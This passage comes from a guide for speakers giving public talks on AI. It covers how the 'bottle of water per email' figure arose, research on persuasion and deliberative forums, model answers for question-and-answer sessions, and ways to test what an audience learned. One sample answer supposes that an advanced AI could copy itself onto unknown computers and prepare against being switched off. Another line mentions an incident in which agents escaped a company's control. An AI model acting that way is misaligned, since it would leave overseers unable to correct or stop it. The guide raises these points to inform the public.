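Only the last change clearly weakened the effect. Without facts, the AI still told participants that the theory was false, but it relied on analogies, stories and appeals to emotion. For example, it might ask someone who doubted the official account of the September 11 attacks to think about the victims and first responders. In the AI's messages, evidence and credible sources were associated with larger drops in belief, but efforts to build rapport were not.

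In the second experiment, belief fell by 14.6 points after a standard conversation and by 1.4 points after a conversation about an unrelated topic such as cats and dogs. A single message tailored to the participant's belief lowered it by 11.8 points. The researchers estimate that one message had about 79% of the standard conversation's effect.

Tone and length may still matter despite these results. The first experiment could reliably detect only differences of at least six or seven points, more than half the standard effect, so it could have missed a smaller one. The version without facts also removed several things at once, including specific claims, sources and logical argument. Most believers still leaned toward their theory afterwards. In the first experiment's standard version, average belief fell from about 81 to 70, and about one in six of those who had leaned toward "true" then leaned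 toward "false".

People may give up the bottle-of-water claim more easily than a conspiracy theory, but the method still suits a speaker. In the short version, the AI used about 590 words over three replies, so each reply would take about a minute and a half to say. The AI also answered the reasons each participant had given. A speaker can do the same by first asking "Where did you hear that?", because someone who saw a newspaper graphic needs a different reply from someone whose town is short of water. A speaker can't find evidence on almost any subject in seconds, as an AI system can, but can prepare thoroughly for the few false claims that come up at every talk.

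### Where the bottle came from

The claim began with a more modest estimate. In 2023, Shaolei Ren, an engineer at the University of California, Riverside, and three colleagues estimated the water behind GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. They assumed about 4 Wh per request and multiplied it by the water used for cooling and for generating electricity. With their American averages:

4 Wh × 4.23 mL/Wh ≈ 17 mL

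A half-litre bottle of water would cover about 30 requests, according to UC Riverside's account of the research. Masley gives a range of about 10 to 50 requests across the locations in the paper.

On September 18, 2024, the *Washington Post* published a graphic that put one 100-word email written with GPT-4 at a little over a bottle, or 519 mL. Ren had calculated the figure for the newspaper, this time assuming 140 Wh for the email:

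140 Wh × 3.7 mL/Wh ≈ 520 mL

The water used per watt-hour was slightly lower than in the 2023 calculation, so the whole increase came from the electricity assumption, which was 35 times the old one. *WaPo is very wrong on ChatGPT energy use* (hauntsaninja, 2025) puts the gap at 175 times by comparing energy per word, since one of the paper's sources gave 4 Wh for a full page.

A reader could have seen that 140 Wh was far too high. It would boil a kettle almost one and a half times. Masley points out that the servers running GPT-4 drew about 10,000 watts:

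140 Wh ÷ 10,000 W = 0.014 h ≈ 50 seconds

One email would therefore have needed a whole server to itself for 50 seconds, but such servers handle many people's requests at once and answer each in a few seconds.

The claim can also be checked against the price of AI, as hauntsaninja, who discloses working for OpenAI, did using public figures. OpenAI charged at most 0.12 cents to generate 100 words with GPT-4o, its main model at the time. At six cents per kWh, 140 Wh of electricity would have cost 0.84 cents, seven times as much. The original GPT-4 was about six times as expensive to use as GPT-4o, but even its price for an email would have been less than the cost of the electricity alone.

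Ren has never published the method behind the 140 Wh, but Masley has reconstructed a likely version from a podcast interview. In it, Ren said that writing two emails with GPT-4 took enough energy to drive a Tesla Model 3 for a mile, or about 137 Wh per email. He had scaled up from small open models, using a rumor that GPT-4 had 1.8 trillion *parameters*, the internal numbers that a model adjusts in training. One of the small models, Llama-3-70B, had 70 billion parameters and used about 5 Wh per email by his team's estimate. GPT-4 would be about 26 times as large, and 26 times 5 Wh is roughly 130 Wh.

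If that is what happened, there were two large errors. The reporting that gave GPT-4's size also said that it used only about 280 billion parameters at a time, which is four times Llama's number, not 26. The Llama figure also came from a test setup, and Microsoft researchers later warned that such measurements could overstate real energy use by 4 to 20 times. After these and two smaller corrections, Masley concludes that the email took between 0.5 and 2.6 Wh. This explanation is a reconstruction, so a speaker should present it as probable, although the 140 Wh assumption itself is certain.

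The figure spread quickly. *Sending One Email With ChatGPT is the Equivalent of Consuming One Bottle* (Crouse, 2024) repeated it two days later, and Fortune's *How much water does AI use?* multiplied it into 27 litres a year for someone who sends one email a week. Space Daily's *We tend to think of AI as a software problem* put it in a headline in June 2026. The headline mentioned that the bottle included the water used to generate electricity, but not that the amount of electricity was unrealistic. Researchers get this wrong too. *Good for the Planet, Bad for Me?* (Klesel and Messer, 2026), a study of energy labels for AI, states that one medium-length GPT-3 response requires half a litre, but the paper it cites spread that amount over dozens of responses.

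### What Ren says now

In a May 2026 email, Ren called the 2024 estimate "time-specific" and said it "should not be used to describe general AI/ChatGPT or today's optimized systems". He now estimates that an average chatbot message uses about 15 mL of water, roughly 5 mL of it in the data center.

| Estimate | Electricity | Water | Messages per half-litre bottle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ren and colleagues, 2023 (GPT-3) | 4 Wh | 17 mL | 30 |
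| Ren for the *Washington Post*, 2024 (GPT-4) | 140 Wh | 519 mL | 1 |
| Ren, 2026 | Not given | 15 mL | 33 |
| A 0.3 Wh message at American averages | 0.3 Wh | 1.6 mL | About 300 |

Some accounts overstate what Ren said. In *Is AI as Bad for the Environment as Everyone Thinks?* (Bateman and Masley, 2026), Masley says that the researcher behind the statistic "no longer agrees with the statistic at all". Ren said that the estimate was out of date, which is different from saying that it was wrong in 2024. A speaker should report what Ren said and argue separately that 140 Wh was never plausible.

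Ren has not decided that AI's water use is unimportant. When Google published its figure of 0.26 mL, he told The Verge, in a passage Masley quotes, "They're just hiding the critical information." In a November 2025 talk, he said nobody knows the true footprint of a query, according to CASW's *Uncovering the tangled story behind AI’s water use*.

Google's figure of about five drops can mislead in the opposite direction because it leaves out the water used at power plants, as Mukherjee (2026) notes in *Today I learned a single Google Gemini query uses about five drops*. A speaker who answers "a bottle" with "five drops" replaces a figure that is far too high with one that is incomplete.

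### Vivid claims are easy to remember

The ADM+S Centre's *Australians aware of AI's environmental costs* (2026) describes online focus groups led by Deborah Lupton. Most participants used AI and had heard that it takes a lot of electricity and water, but few had connected this with their own use. They were more likely to remember vivid comparisons, such as that "just one prompt is enough to kill a tree" or that generating a sentence is "like pouring five litres of water down the drain".

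Five litres is ten bottles, which is ten times the *Washington Post* figure. That much water would cover more than 300 chatbot messages at Ren's current rate, and about 3,000 at 1.6 mL each. The claim about the tree is harder to check because it includes no explanation of how a prompt would kill one.

The study suggests that communication about AI's environmental effects should be more "visible, embodied and relatable". That is good advice for speakers on either side of the subject, but the focus groups also show that a comparison can be memorable and false. Focus groups can't show how common these beliefs are among Australians, or whether an accurate comparison would have been as memorable.

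A kitchen measure is worth trying because people can picture it, while "1.6 millilitres" is very hard to remember. A teaspoon holds 5 mL and a tablespoon 15 mL, so a short message takes between a third of a teaspoon and a tablespoon of water. The lower figure is the estimate at American averages, and the higher one is Ren's.

### What environmental messages do to an audience

Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, tested how people respond to reading only one side. They randomly assigned 2,142 Americans to read a positive text, a negative text or nothing. The positive text said AI could cut energy use in buildings by about 8% by 2050, or by 40% if combined with energy policies and cleaner power. The negative text said adding AI to every Google search would use 29.2 TWh of electricity a year, as much as Ireland uses.

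Everyone then answered questions on scales from −100 to 100. The table shows how far each text moved the average answer, compared with people who read nothing.

| Question | Positive text | Negative text |
|---|---|---|
| Will AI be good for the environment? | +20.5 | −29.4 |
| Will AI be good for humanity? | No clear change | −10.5 |
| Should AI companies face stricter environmental rules? | −4.2 (could be chance) | +5.4 |
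| Will you use chatbots more? | No clear change | −9.3 |

People who read nothing averaged 8.5 on the first question, so one paragraph turned a mildly favorable view into a clearly unfavorable one. Whether the text credited a scientist or a news article made almost no difference. The negative text also made people gloomier about AI's effect on their own lives and work, though those results depended on the researchers' statistical adjustments.

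After reading either text, people rated themselves as less informed about AI and the environment, by about 4 to 5 points from an average near 49. Brodeur and colleagues suggest that readers hadn't previously reconciled AI's energy use with its potential to save energy. People can feel less informed because they have learned that a subject is more complicated than they thought. But the researchers didn't test knowledge, so these readers may only have become less sure of themselves.

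The negative text also shows that a message can persuade people with a figure that a later estimate contradicts. The text gave 29.2 TWh a year for Google alone, but the IEA's 2026 calculation for all the world's internet searches is less than 5 TWh, under a fifth of that. Some people who read the text may still worry that Google search could use as much electricity as Ireland.

Messages can also change behavior without explaining anything. Klesel and Messer asked 365 people in the United Kingdom to choose between two AI models, one with five stars for performance and one with three. Some also saw an energy-efficiency label, like those on European refrigerators, that gave the stronger model an F and the weaker one a B. The share choosing the weaker model was 4.7% without the label and 39.3% with it.

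Both choices secretly led to the same model, but people who had seen the label and chosen the "weaker" one were less satisfied, with a median rating of 5.33 against 6.00. Klesel and Messer attribute this to a placebo effect, in which people experienced worse quality because they expected it. That is plausible, but people chose their own model, and those who chose the efficient one may have been harder to please. The study also didn't compare satisfaction between everyone who saw the label and everyone who didn't, so it can't show that labels lower satisfaction overall.

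The label showed grades but no watt-hours, so participants couldn't tell whether their choice saved much energy. Over a few short messages, that choice would save very little.

A much smaller study, *GPTFOOTPRINT* (Graves, Peng and colleagues, 2025), gave people amounts. For a week, nine students used a browser extension that converted their ChatGPT queries into cups of water and hours of light from a bulb. The students said they had learned a lot, and several felt guilty, but their total number of queries rose by about 19%. With nine people, one student's writing deadline could account for much of that. The extension also assumed 2.9 Wh per query, nine times the later Microsoft estimate for an ordinary reply, so the students became more aware of their energy use but learned a figure that was probably much too high.

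### When personal footprints crowd out public action

Climate research gives some reason to be cautious when answering a question about one email with a figure for one email. Stanford reports on a trial that tested ways of teaching people how much various personal choices do for the climate, with nearly 4,000 American participants. One group ranked 21 actions, such as recycling and skipping a long flight, and received immediate feedback. Another group only read the information, and a control group received none.

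Both ways of teaching made people more committed to the lifestyle changes that reduce emissions most, but less committed to collective action, such as voting for candidates who support climate policies or joining a demonstration. Madalina Vlasceanu, the senior researcher, called this "a problem". The university's account doesn't give the size of the drop, and the trial measured only what people said they would do.

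Nobody has run a similar experiment on AI, but a talk that spends ten minutes on the water used to answer each listener's messages could leave them thinking of AI's environmental effects as a matter of personal habits, when companies, utilities and regulators make the larger decisions. People in the trial also cared more about effectiveness when considering collective action than when considering changes to their own lives. A speaker who mentions a public hearing on a data center should therefore say what the hearing can change.

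### Overcorrection

*Overcorrection* means replacing a false belief with the opposite false belief, or making people doubt true claims too. For example, a listener who is accurately told that a short chatbot message uses very little energy may conclude that AI's energy use doesn't matter. That doesn't follow, because short chats account for only a small part of AI's electricity use.

People do seem to stretch facts about AI in this way. In the experiment by Brodeur and colleagues, the positive text was about saving energy in buildings, but it made readers 8 points more willing to pay for a chatbot subscription. They apparently treated "AI" as a single thing. Readers could just as easily apply a reassuring fact about chatbot messages to data centers, though no study has tested that.

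An accurate national total for data centers' water use can hide a local problem on peak days. *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* (Han, Li, Ren and colleagues, 2026) projects that American data centers could account for roughly 0.6% to 1.1% of the water drawn from public systems in 2030. But where data centers cool by evaporation, their use on the peak day is often six times their daily average and sometimes more than ten times. At six times the average, a site that averages half a million gallons a day would use three million on the hottest day, when other customers also use the most.

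A town has to build enough pipes and treatment plants for the day of highest demand. When a company asked for six million gallons a day in Newton County, Georgia, a representative of the local water authority said, "we just don't have the water". Han and colleagues estimate that new American data centers could need between 697 million and 1,451 million gallons of extra daily capacity by 2030 if they use water as intensively as in 2024. New York City uses about 1,000 million gallons on an average day. If efficiency improves rapidly, the estimate falls to between 227 million and 604 million. Saying that data centers use about 1% of public water is fair nationally, but it gives people in a place like Newton County the wrong impression of the demand on their local supply.

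The other kind of overcorrection makes people suspicious of everything. *Real Solutions for Fake News?* (Clayton et al., 2020) found that a general warning about misleading news made people less likely to believe true headlines too. A warning like "Most of what you read about AI and the environment is nonsense" could lead listeners to dismiss accurate reports about gas turbines or electricity bills, so a speaker should correct only the false claim.

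### A wording that limits the correction

This version overcorrects:

> "That's a myth. A prompt uses about five drops of water, so you can stop worrying about AI and water."

The first half relies on Google's partial figure, and the second half jumps from one prompt to all of AI. It also gives no reason for rejecting the bottle, so the listener has to choose between two unexplained numbers. A better answer takes about a minute:

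> "A short chatbot message uses somewhere between a third of a teaspoon and a tablespoon of water, including the water used to generate its electricity. You may have heard that a chatbot uses a bottle of water to write one email. That figure came from a 2024 newspaper graphic, which assumed that writing the email took as much electricity as driving a Tesla half a mile. Other estimates were far lower, and the researcher who made this one says it shouldn't be used for today's systems. If you're worried about water, AI agents and large data centers are worth asking about. Agents working on long jobs can use far more water than a short message does, and a large data center can strain a town's water supply on the hottest days."

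The answer follows the handbook's four steps, then explains in two sentences where the correction no longer applies. It mentions the bottle only once and says "far more" instead of giving a figure, because saying that an agent's job can take a bottle or more might revive the claim the speaker has just corrected. If someone asks for the figure, the speaker should say that one heavy user's average agent prompt came to about a bottle and a half, with a wide range of uncertainty.

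No experiment has tested this wording, and some listeners will remember only the spoonful. Speakers can adjust the last part to the audience. Software engineers need to hear more about agents, while people living near a proposed data center need to hear about its peak water use, perhaps before anything about chatbot messages. When there is time for only one or two sentences, the limit on the correction is more important than the story of the newspaper graphic:

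> "A short chatbot message uses about a spoonful of water or less, but a data center can still be a problem for the town it's in."

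## Running the question-and-answer session

In a question-and-answer session, the audience chooses the subject, and the speaker has only a few seconds to decide what kind of answer each question needs. Only one study has looked closely at a public event of this kind about catastrophic AI risk, but people have questioned AI experts at much greater length in organized public dialogues in several countries.

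### The Harvard event

The March 2026 Harvard event lasted about an hour. Nate Soares spoke for 13 minutes on why sufficiently advanced AI could wipe out humanity. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then talked with him for 35 minutes, raising objections collected beforehand from academics, people outside universities and the AI safety community. The audience asked questions for the last 13 minutes.

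About 180 people attended, and Kestin and Soares could match the before and after surveys of 89. Each respondent picked one of seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power, and the researchers counted each answer as the midpoint of its range. The median rose from 50% to 70% and the mean from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median exaggerates the change because it can only move by a whole range, here from 40–60% to 60–80%. Of the 89 respondents, 54 gave the same answer both times, 29 raised their estimate and 6 lowered it.

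The changes depended on how much people said they had already heard about the subject. The table leaves out one person who had heard nothing.

| Heard about the arguments before | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 9 | 0 | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 12 | 3 | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 7 | 1 | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0 | 2 | −4 points |

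Kestin and Soares suggest that the experts were better able to engage with Kestin's objections. A simpler explanation is that the experts had already heard most of the arguments. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) describes a similar result among AI experts, who became slightly more concerned after reading articles on AI safety, but the change was small enough to be due to chance. Two experts out of ten could also have lowered their estimates by chance.

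The survey asked about prior familiarity only after the event. Some people who had just changed their minds may have decided they hadn't known much beforehand, which would make the pattern in the table look stronger than it was.

The share of people who were very or completely confident in their estimate also rose, from 17% to 28%. Confidence rose most among people who had heard only a little about the topic before, by 0.8 points on a five-point scale. Kestin and Soares see this as a sign that people had gained clarity. But these newcomers became more confident in a forecast on which AI researchers disagree enormously, after about an hour with one speaker who holds a strong view. Without a test of knowledge, we can't tell whether they understood the arguments or only found the speaker convincing.

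The study also has the usual limits of a pre/post survey with a self-selected audience and no comparison group. Before the event, 57% of respondents already put the risk at 40% or higher. Soares, who leads MIRI, gave the talk and helped write up the study. The study also can't separate the effect of the audience's questions from that of the talk or the conversation, though a third survey just before the questions would have helped.

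### When people question experts for longer

In a *deliberative poll*, researchers recruit people who resemble the population and survey them. The participants then read balanced briefing materials, discuss them in small groups, question experts with competing views, and take the survey again. In October 2023, Meta and Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab held one online about chatbots, with 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) reports that the share who thought AI had a positive impact rose by 4 to 9 percentage points in each country. The share who agreed that chatbots replicate biases in their training data also rose, by over 11 points in Spain and the United States, so people can evidently learn about a fault in AI and still come to see it more favorably.

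Another forum, in November 2025, asked 319 Americans about AI glasses and similar devices. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) reports that the share who thought AI had a positive impact on their lives rose from 38% to 47%. This forum also tested knowledge:

| Question | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| What "frontier AI" means | 51% | 79% |
| What AI wearables are | 46% | 60% |
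| What a language model's "hallucinations" are | 38% | 55% |
| How AI models learn | 40% | 47% |
| What kind of data language models use | 12% | 13% |

Participants learned the meanings of terms much better than they learned how AI works. The discussions were mainly about glasses, so the experts may have said little about training. A control group also took both surveys, but the lab's report compares the two groups only before the event, so some of the gains could come from seeing the questions twice. Still, a speaker who wants people to understand how a chatbot works should explain it in the talk rather than rely on the audience to ask about it.

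A *citizens' assembly* is a group of people, chosen at least partly by lot, who meet for several days, question experts and write recommendations. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes one in which 40 residents of French-speaking Switzerland met for four days at the technical university EPFL. The 39 who completed a survey at the end reported, on average, a more favorable view of AI than before. The strongest evidence that such events can change opinion comes from an experiment with a control group by Sveinung Arnesen and colleagues. According to Stanford CDDRL's *Science and Technology*, participants became more supportive of using AI in decision-making after they learned about specific uses.

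People at Harvard became more worried about AI, while people in these dialogues became more favorable to it. The two results are compatible, since someone can expect AI to improve daily life and also put the risk of catastrophe at 10%. But the audiences also heard different things. The Harvard audience listened to a campaigner against the most advanced AI. Meta, which sells AI glasses, organized two of the dialogues, although outside advisers vetted the briefing materials. Questioning experts doesn't seem to shift opinion in any one direction, so whoever chooses the experts and the materials may have a lot of influence.

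### Choosing and introducing the speaker

Organizers may not be able to find a neutral expert. *Experts and evidence* (Roberts et al., 2020) studied three citizens' juries on Scottish wind farms, each of which was supposed to hear one neutral witness, two in favor and two against. The organizers approached 25 people to recruit seven, including a member of their own board because they could find nobody else. Organizers in Oregon also had particular trouble finding neutral witnesses. People willing to give up a Saturday for no fee tend to have strong views, and the same is probably true of people who give evening talks about AI.

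Audiences trust some kinds of speaker more than others. In a Swiss survey of 734 people, taken before the assembly, 57% had high trust in universities and research institutes to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 10% for technology companies and under 2% for social media companies. The survey may overstate trust in universities, because it came from a university and only about 10% of the people contacted replied. But American and European polls also show distrust of AI developers.

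It is less clear that the speaker's identity affects what people believe afterward. When Brodeur and colleagues credited a text about AI and the environment to a scientist or to a news article, it made almost no difference. Their participants read only one paragraph, though, and an audience that watches someone for an hour has much more time to form an opinion of the speaker. On this evidence, an organizer should care more about whether a speaker knows the subject and answers honestly than about their title.

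A speaker with a strong view can still give a fair talk if the audience knows about it. The introduction should cover the speaker's employer, funding and aims:

> "I work for a nonprofit that wants governments to stop the development of the most advanced AI. It pays my salary, and I've written a book on the subject that's for sale in the lobby. I'll try to tell you when I'm giving you a fact and when I'm giving you my opinion."

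Someone who works for an AI company should mention any shares they own, because the value of those shares may depend on how people see AI. *Inclusion and diversity among expert witnesses in deliberative mini-publics* (Roberts et al., 2022) reviews 23 public dialogues and recommends that organizers also explain how they chose their experts. An organizer could say, for example, "We asked three people, and she was the one who was free."

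Speakers may lose little by telling the audience that they hope to change minds. In the experiment by Costello and colleagues, warning people that an AI system would try to change their minds made no clear difference to the result, though people may react differently to a human speaker.

### A procedure for taking questions

The procedure has seven steps:

1. Collect questions before the session.
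2. Choose a moderator who will press objections.
3. Disclose the speaker's employer and interests.
4. Restate each question neutrally.
5. Answer first and explain second.
6. Say whether the answer is a fact, a forecast or a value judgment.
7. Admit what is unknown.

Only two of these steps, disclosing interests and admitting uncertainty, are close to anything tested in experiments, and none of those experiments took place in a live session. The other five are based on the practice of people who run public dialogues, or on judgment alone.

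**Collecting questions.** The first people to raise their hands may not want to know what everyone else wants to know. *Scaling dialogue for democracy* warns that people who choose to speak up in public debate are likely to be unrepresentative. In Stanford's forums, small groups develop questions for the experts together. A library can get some of the same benefit by handing out cards and giving people sitting together three minutes to agree on one question. Involve's *Generative learning*, a standard for citizens' assemblies, says that members should set their own questions and have enough time to ask them.

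Questions collected a week ahead also show the speaker what to prepare. *Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities* (2026) lists the three themes with the most support in a statewide online program open to every resident: holding AI companies accountable for harm, protecting people and the environment from AI's resource needs, and setting rules for safe use. A speaker who has prepared only for questions about extinction could struggle with an audience that has these priorities.

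Some questions will usually be left over. In the Scottish juries, witnesses answered these in writing before the next meeting, and a speaker can do the same by email.

**Pressing objections.** A moderator can raise a strong objection that nobody in the audience has thought of, as Kestin did. The moderator doesn't have to disagree with the speaker, but should ask critics for their best arguments beforehand and follow up when the speaker avoids the point. It helps to have a question like this ready: "You've told us why it might happen. What's the best reason to think it won't?" In the AI glasses forum, an AI system ran the small groups, and 20% of participants agreed that it sometimes tried to influence the group's opinions. Audiences could suspect a human moderator with a known position of the same thing, so the moderator should disclose their interests too.

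Restating the question lets everyone hear it and gives the speaker time to think. The restatement should drop the hostile wording but keep the accusation. If someone asks, "Why are you people hiding how much water this thing wastes?", a fair version is "You're asking how much water AI uses, and whether companies are being honest about it." Leaving out the second half would dodge what the person most wanted to know. The speaker can then ask whether the restatement is right.

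A speaker should start each answer with "Yes", "No", "Probably not", "Nobody knows" or something equally direct, and then give the reason. *Beyond Polarization* (Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues, 2026) found that changes of opinion in deliberations were related to how well people justified their statements, not to how novel the statements were. A direct answer with a good reason is therefore enough, even if it isn't surprising.

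A citizens' panel in Belgium shows why it helps to separate fact, forecast and value when answering questions. According to Missions Publiques (2024), 60 people drawn by lot spent three months discussing AI. Connected by Data's *Belgian Citizens' Panel on AI* (2024) reports that they were surprised to learn that the European Union's AI Act treated deepfakes as low risk, and recommended treating them as high risk. The Act's classification of deepfakes is a matter of fact, though people at the launch of the panel's report debated whether the Act already covered some political deepfakes adequately. What the classification should be depends partly on values, and the panel had as much right to a view on that as any lawyer. An expert who had answered "No, deepfakes aren't high risk" would have confused the current classification with what it should be.

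**Admitting what is unknown.** The *AI 2030 Scenarios Report* from GO-Science, the British government's science office, says plainly, "We don’t know what the most advanced models will be capable of". Van der Bles and colleagues found that giving a numerical range around a figure reduced trust only slightly, so a speaker can probably give one without losing much trust.

"I don't know" can mean several things, and the speaker should say which. Nobody knows when AI will match the best human experts. AI companies probably know how much energy their agents use but haven't published it. The speaker may have forgotten how much water a local data center uses, and can look it up and email the answer.

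### Eight likely questions

The answers below are three or four sentences long, which leaves time for a follow-up. No study has tested them. Speakers should put them in their own words, because an audience can usually tell when someone is reciting.

"Can't we just unplug it?" is a sensible question, and the answer should treat it as one.

> "Usually, yes, and we should make sure it stays that way. Turning a system off gets harder if it has copied itself onto computers we don't know about, or if a hospital can't run without it. A very capable system might also expect us to try and prepare for it. That's a worry about future AI more than about the chatbot on your phone."

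If the questioner asks whether anything like this has happened, the speaker can describe the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, in which OpenAI temporarily lost control of some agents.

"Isn't this hype to sell AI?" can refer to warnings about AI or to promises about it. At a public event in London documented by the Royal Academy of Engineering, one participant complained of "false optimism", with AI presented as a fix for everything while services for people were quietly cut. A speaker who isn't sure which kind of hype the questioner has in mind should ask. If it is the warnings, the speaker could say:

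> "Some of it may be, because companies gain when people think their products are powerful. But plenty of people who are worried don't sell AI. In February 2026, more than 100 experts published a report on AI's capabilities and risks, backed by more than 30 countries and international organizations. They don't all agree on how likely a catastrophe is, but you can look at their evidence without taking a company's word for it."

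The figures come from techUK's *The release of the international AI safety report 2026* (2026). The speaker shouldn't present 30 governments' backing of the report as evidence that they expect a disaster. Campaigners can also have something to sell, and a speaker who is selling a book at the event should say so again during the question-and-answer session.

"Should I stop using it?" combines a fact about energy with a personal choice.

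> "If you mostly type short questions, you don't need to stop because of the electricity. Ten a day add about 0.02% to what a typical American home uses. You may have other reasons to stop, such as privacy or not wanting to support these companies, and those are up to you. If you're worried about a data center near you, going to the public hearing will probably do more than giving up a chatbot."

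The speaker should first check that the person doesn't run coding agents all day.

The speaker should begin with the direct answer to every question except "What do you think the odds are?" For that question, the speaker should give the range of expert estimates before any single number.

> "In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, about half put the chance of extinction or permanent loss of control at 5% or less, and nearly half put it at 10% or more. My guess is 10%, but I can't prove it. I'd lower it if developers could reliably tell why their systems do what they do."

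The 10% is only an example. A speaker who has no estimate should say "I don't have a number I could defend" rather than make one up to satisfy the questioner. Listeners learn from the last sentence what the guess depends on, so they can disagree with the reasoning and not just the number.

Someone who asks "Will it take my job?" is asking for a forecast about their own life. In the Swiss survey, 34% thought AI was likely to replace or deeply transform their job within five years and 39% thought it unlikely, so people in the same audience may expect opposite answers.

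> "I don't know, and I'd be wary of anyone who says they do. It depends on how much of your work AI can do reliably and how quickly your employer and customers will accept that. What do you do?"

The most useful part of the answer is the question at the end, where the speaker asks what the person does for work. A translator and a roofer need different answers, and knowing the person's job lets the speaker talk about particular tasks.

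"How can I tell when a chatbot is wrong?" tempts speakers to give a general warning. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes" (2026)* tested more detailed warnings for people who use language models to look up health information. Concrete examples made the risks easier to notice and lowered trust, but didn't make people more confident about deciding when to rely on a chatbot. One participant concluded that AI "can not be trusted". People need a way to decide as well as a warning:

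> "You usually can't tell from how it sounds. If a mistake could cost you money or hurt someone, I'd check the answer somewhere else, such as with a pharmacist or on an official website. I wouldn't worry about it for a pasta recipe."

"Why don't we just stop building it?" is partly about whether stopping is possible and partly about whether it would be right.

> "Governments could try, and some researchers want them to. The hard part is getting rival companies and countries to stop together, and checking that they have. Stopping could also mean waiting longer for things like new medicines, and experts shouldn't be the only ones to decide whether that's worth it."

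If someone asks who should decide how fast frontier AI develops, one proposal is a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of AI companies and national governments. The political theorist Hélène Landemore calls for this in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026).

The hardest question may come from a teenager who asks, "I'm fourteen. Is AI going to kill us before I grow up?" The teenager needs a true answer without a lecture on probability.

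> "I don't think that's likely, and many people who study AI agree with me, though nobody can promise it won't happen. It makes sense that you're scared, but a lot of adults are working to make AI safe, and it isn't your job to fix it. Who did you come with tonight? I'm happy to talk with you both afterward."

A speaker who thinks an AI catastrophe is likely shouldn't tell a frightened child that it isn't, but can truthfully say, "Nobody knows, but many people who study AI think it's unlikely." The speaker also shouldn't ask the child to sign a petition, or use the child's fear to show the rest of the audience how serious the problem is. None of the studies of AI audiences tested how to answer a child, so a teacher or parent who knows the child may have better advice.

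### Three failures

A speaker who knows a lot can turn an answer into a second talk. Asked whether people can just unplug AI, the speaker begins:

> "To answer that properly, I have to go back to how neural networks developed in the 1980s…"

By the end of a four-minute answer, the questioner has forgotten the question. If each question takes half a minute to ask, a 13-minute session like Harvard's has time for ten 45-second answers but fewer than three four-minute ones. The Scottish juries gave witnesses 10 to 15 minutes to speak and then 20 minutes for questions. A jury on nuclear power in Australia heard four ten-minute presentations and then questioned the witnesses together for 45 minutes.

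Long answers may come from a low opinion of the audience. At least three of the Scottish witnesses thought their role was to educate the jurors, and four doubted how much jurors could learn. One told Roberts et al., "I don’t think people exercise a huge amount of thought". Under Involve's standard, witnesses should support the members' discussion and not lead it. A speaker who notices an answer running long can stop and ask, "Does that answer your question, or did you mean something else?"

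False balance usually comes from a wish to be fair. Someone asks whether a short chatbot message uses a bottle of water, and the speaker replies:

> "Some people say it's a bottle and others say it's a few drops. The experts disagree, so you'll have to make up your own mind."

Experts disagree about how much water a short message uses, but current estimates run from about a third of a teaspoon to a tablespoon, so none is close to a bottle. A fair answer is "No, a spoonful or less", followed by an explanation of why estimates differ. Speakers can also misrepresent disagreement about forecasts by quoting one scientist who thinks catastrophe is almost impossible and another who thinks it almost certain, which leaves out the many researchers in between.

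The third failure is quick and often gets a laugh. An older man asks whether robots will take over, and the speaker says:

> "I think somebody's been watching too much *Terminator*!"

The man still doesn't know the answer, and anyone else with a simple question now has a reason to keep quiet. The joke also dismisses a reasonable worry, because many researchers take the danger of losing control of AI seriously, even if robots are the wrong picture of it. A better reply would be "Probably not robots like the ones in films, but some researchers do worry about losing control of AI. Is it the robots that bother you, or the idea that we couldn't stop it?" A speaker who has already made the joke can still apologize and answer the question.

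## Measuring whether understanding improved

After a talk, organizers often ask people in the audience whether they learned a lot. Those who liked the speaker will tend to say yes, whether or not they could explain anything they heard. To find out whether the talk taught anything, organizers have to ask questions that people can get wrong, and know how many would have answered correctly without the talk.

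### Why "I learned a lot" isn't enough

TheScienceBreaker's *Are students learning as much as they think they are?* describes a randomized experiment in a Harvard physics course. Half of the students listened to a smooth lecture, while the other half tried the same problems in small groups before the teacher explained the solutions. The halves swapped for the next class. Both times, the students who had tried the problems first scored higher on a test but felt they had learned less. A polished speaker could get excellent feedback from an audience that learned little. *Cognitive perspectives on maintaining physicians’ medical expertise* cites research in which students thought they had learned more from a lecturer who stood upright and made eye contact, even when they hadn't.

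Learners can sometimes tell which teaching method taught them more. *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School* found that medical students felt they learned more in active sessions than in lectures, perhaps because older students are better at judging their own learning.

People can also feel they have learned a lot from someone who misinforms them. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had AI systems and human persuaders discuss British policies with people by text. People's feeling of having learned a lot was as strongly associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones.

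Asking people how much they know about AI is no better. *Beyond AI Literacy* (Verí, 2026) combined three studies in which German-speaking adults rated their own AI knowledge and took a test. The correlation between ratings and scores was 0.055, too small to distinguish from zero, though all three studies came from one research program. *How to Assess AI Literacy* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) found only weak correlations among 288 teachers in Taiwan. Some teachers overrated themselves and others underrated themselves, so subtracting the same number of points from everyone's rating wouldn't correct the errors.

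Agreement with "I am more concerned" measures concern rather than understanding, since a listener can become more worried by misunderstanding a talk. An organizer who wants to know about concern should ask about it and report it separately from knowledge.

### Six sample items

The first two items are factual, and the next two ask for a rough quantity.

1. In a 2023 survey, how likely did AI researchers think it was that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad? *Nearly all said under 1% / Nearly all said over 50% / Their answers ranged from 0% to over 50% / Not sure*
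2. Where do the sentences in a chatbot's answer come from? *Programmers wrote them in advance / The chatbot finds them in a database / The chatbot builds them piece by piece from patterns it learned / Not sure*
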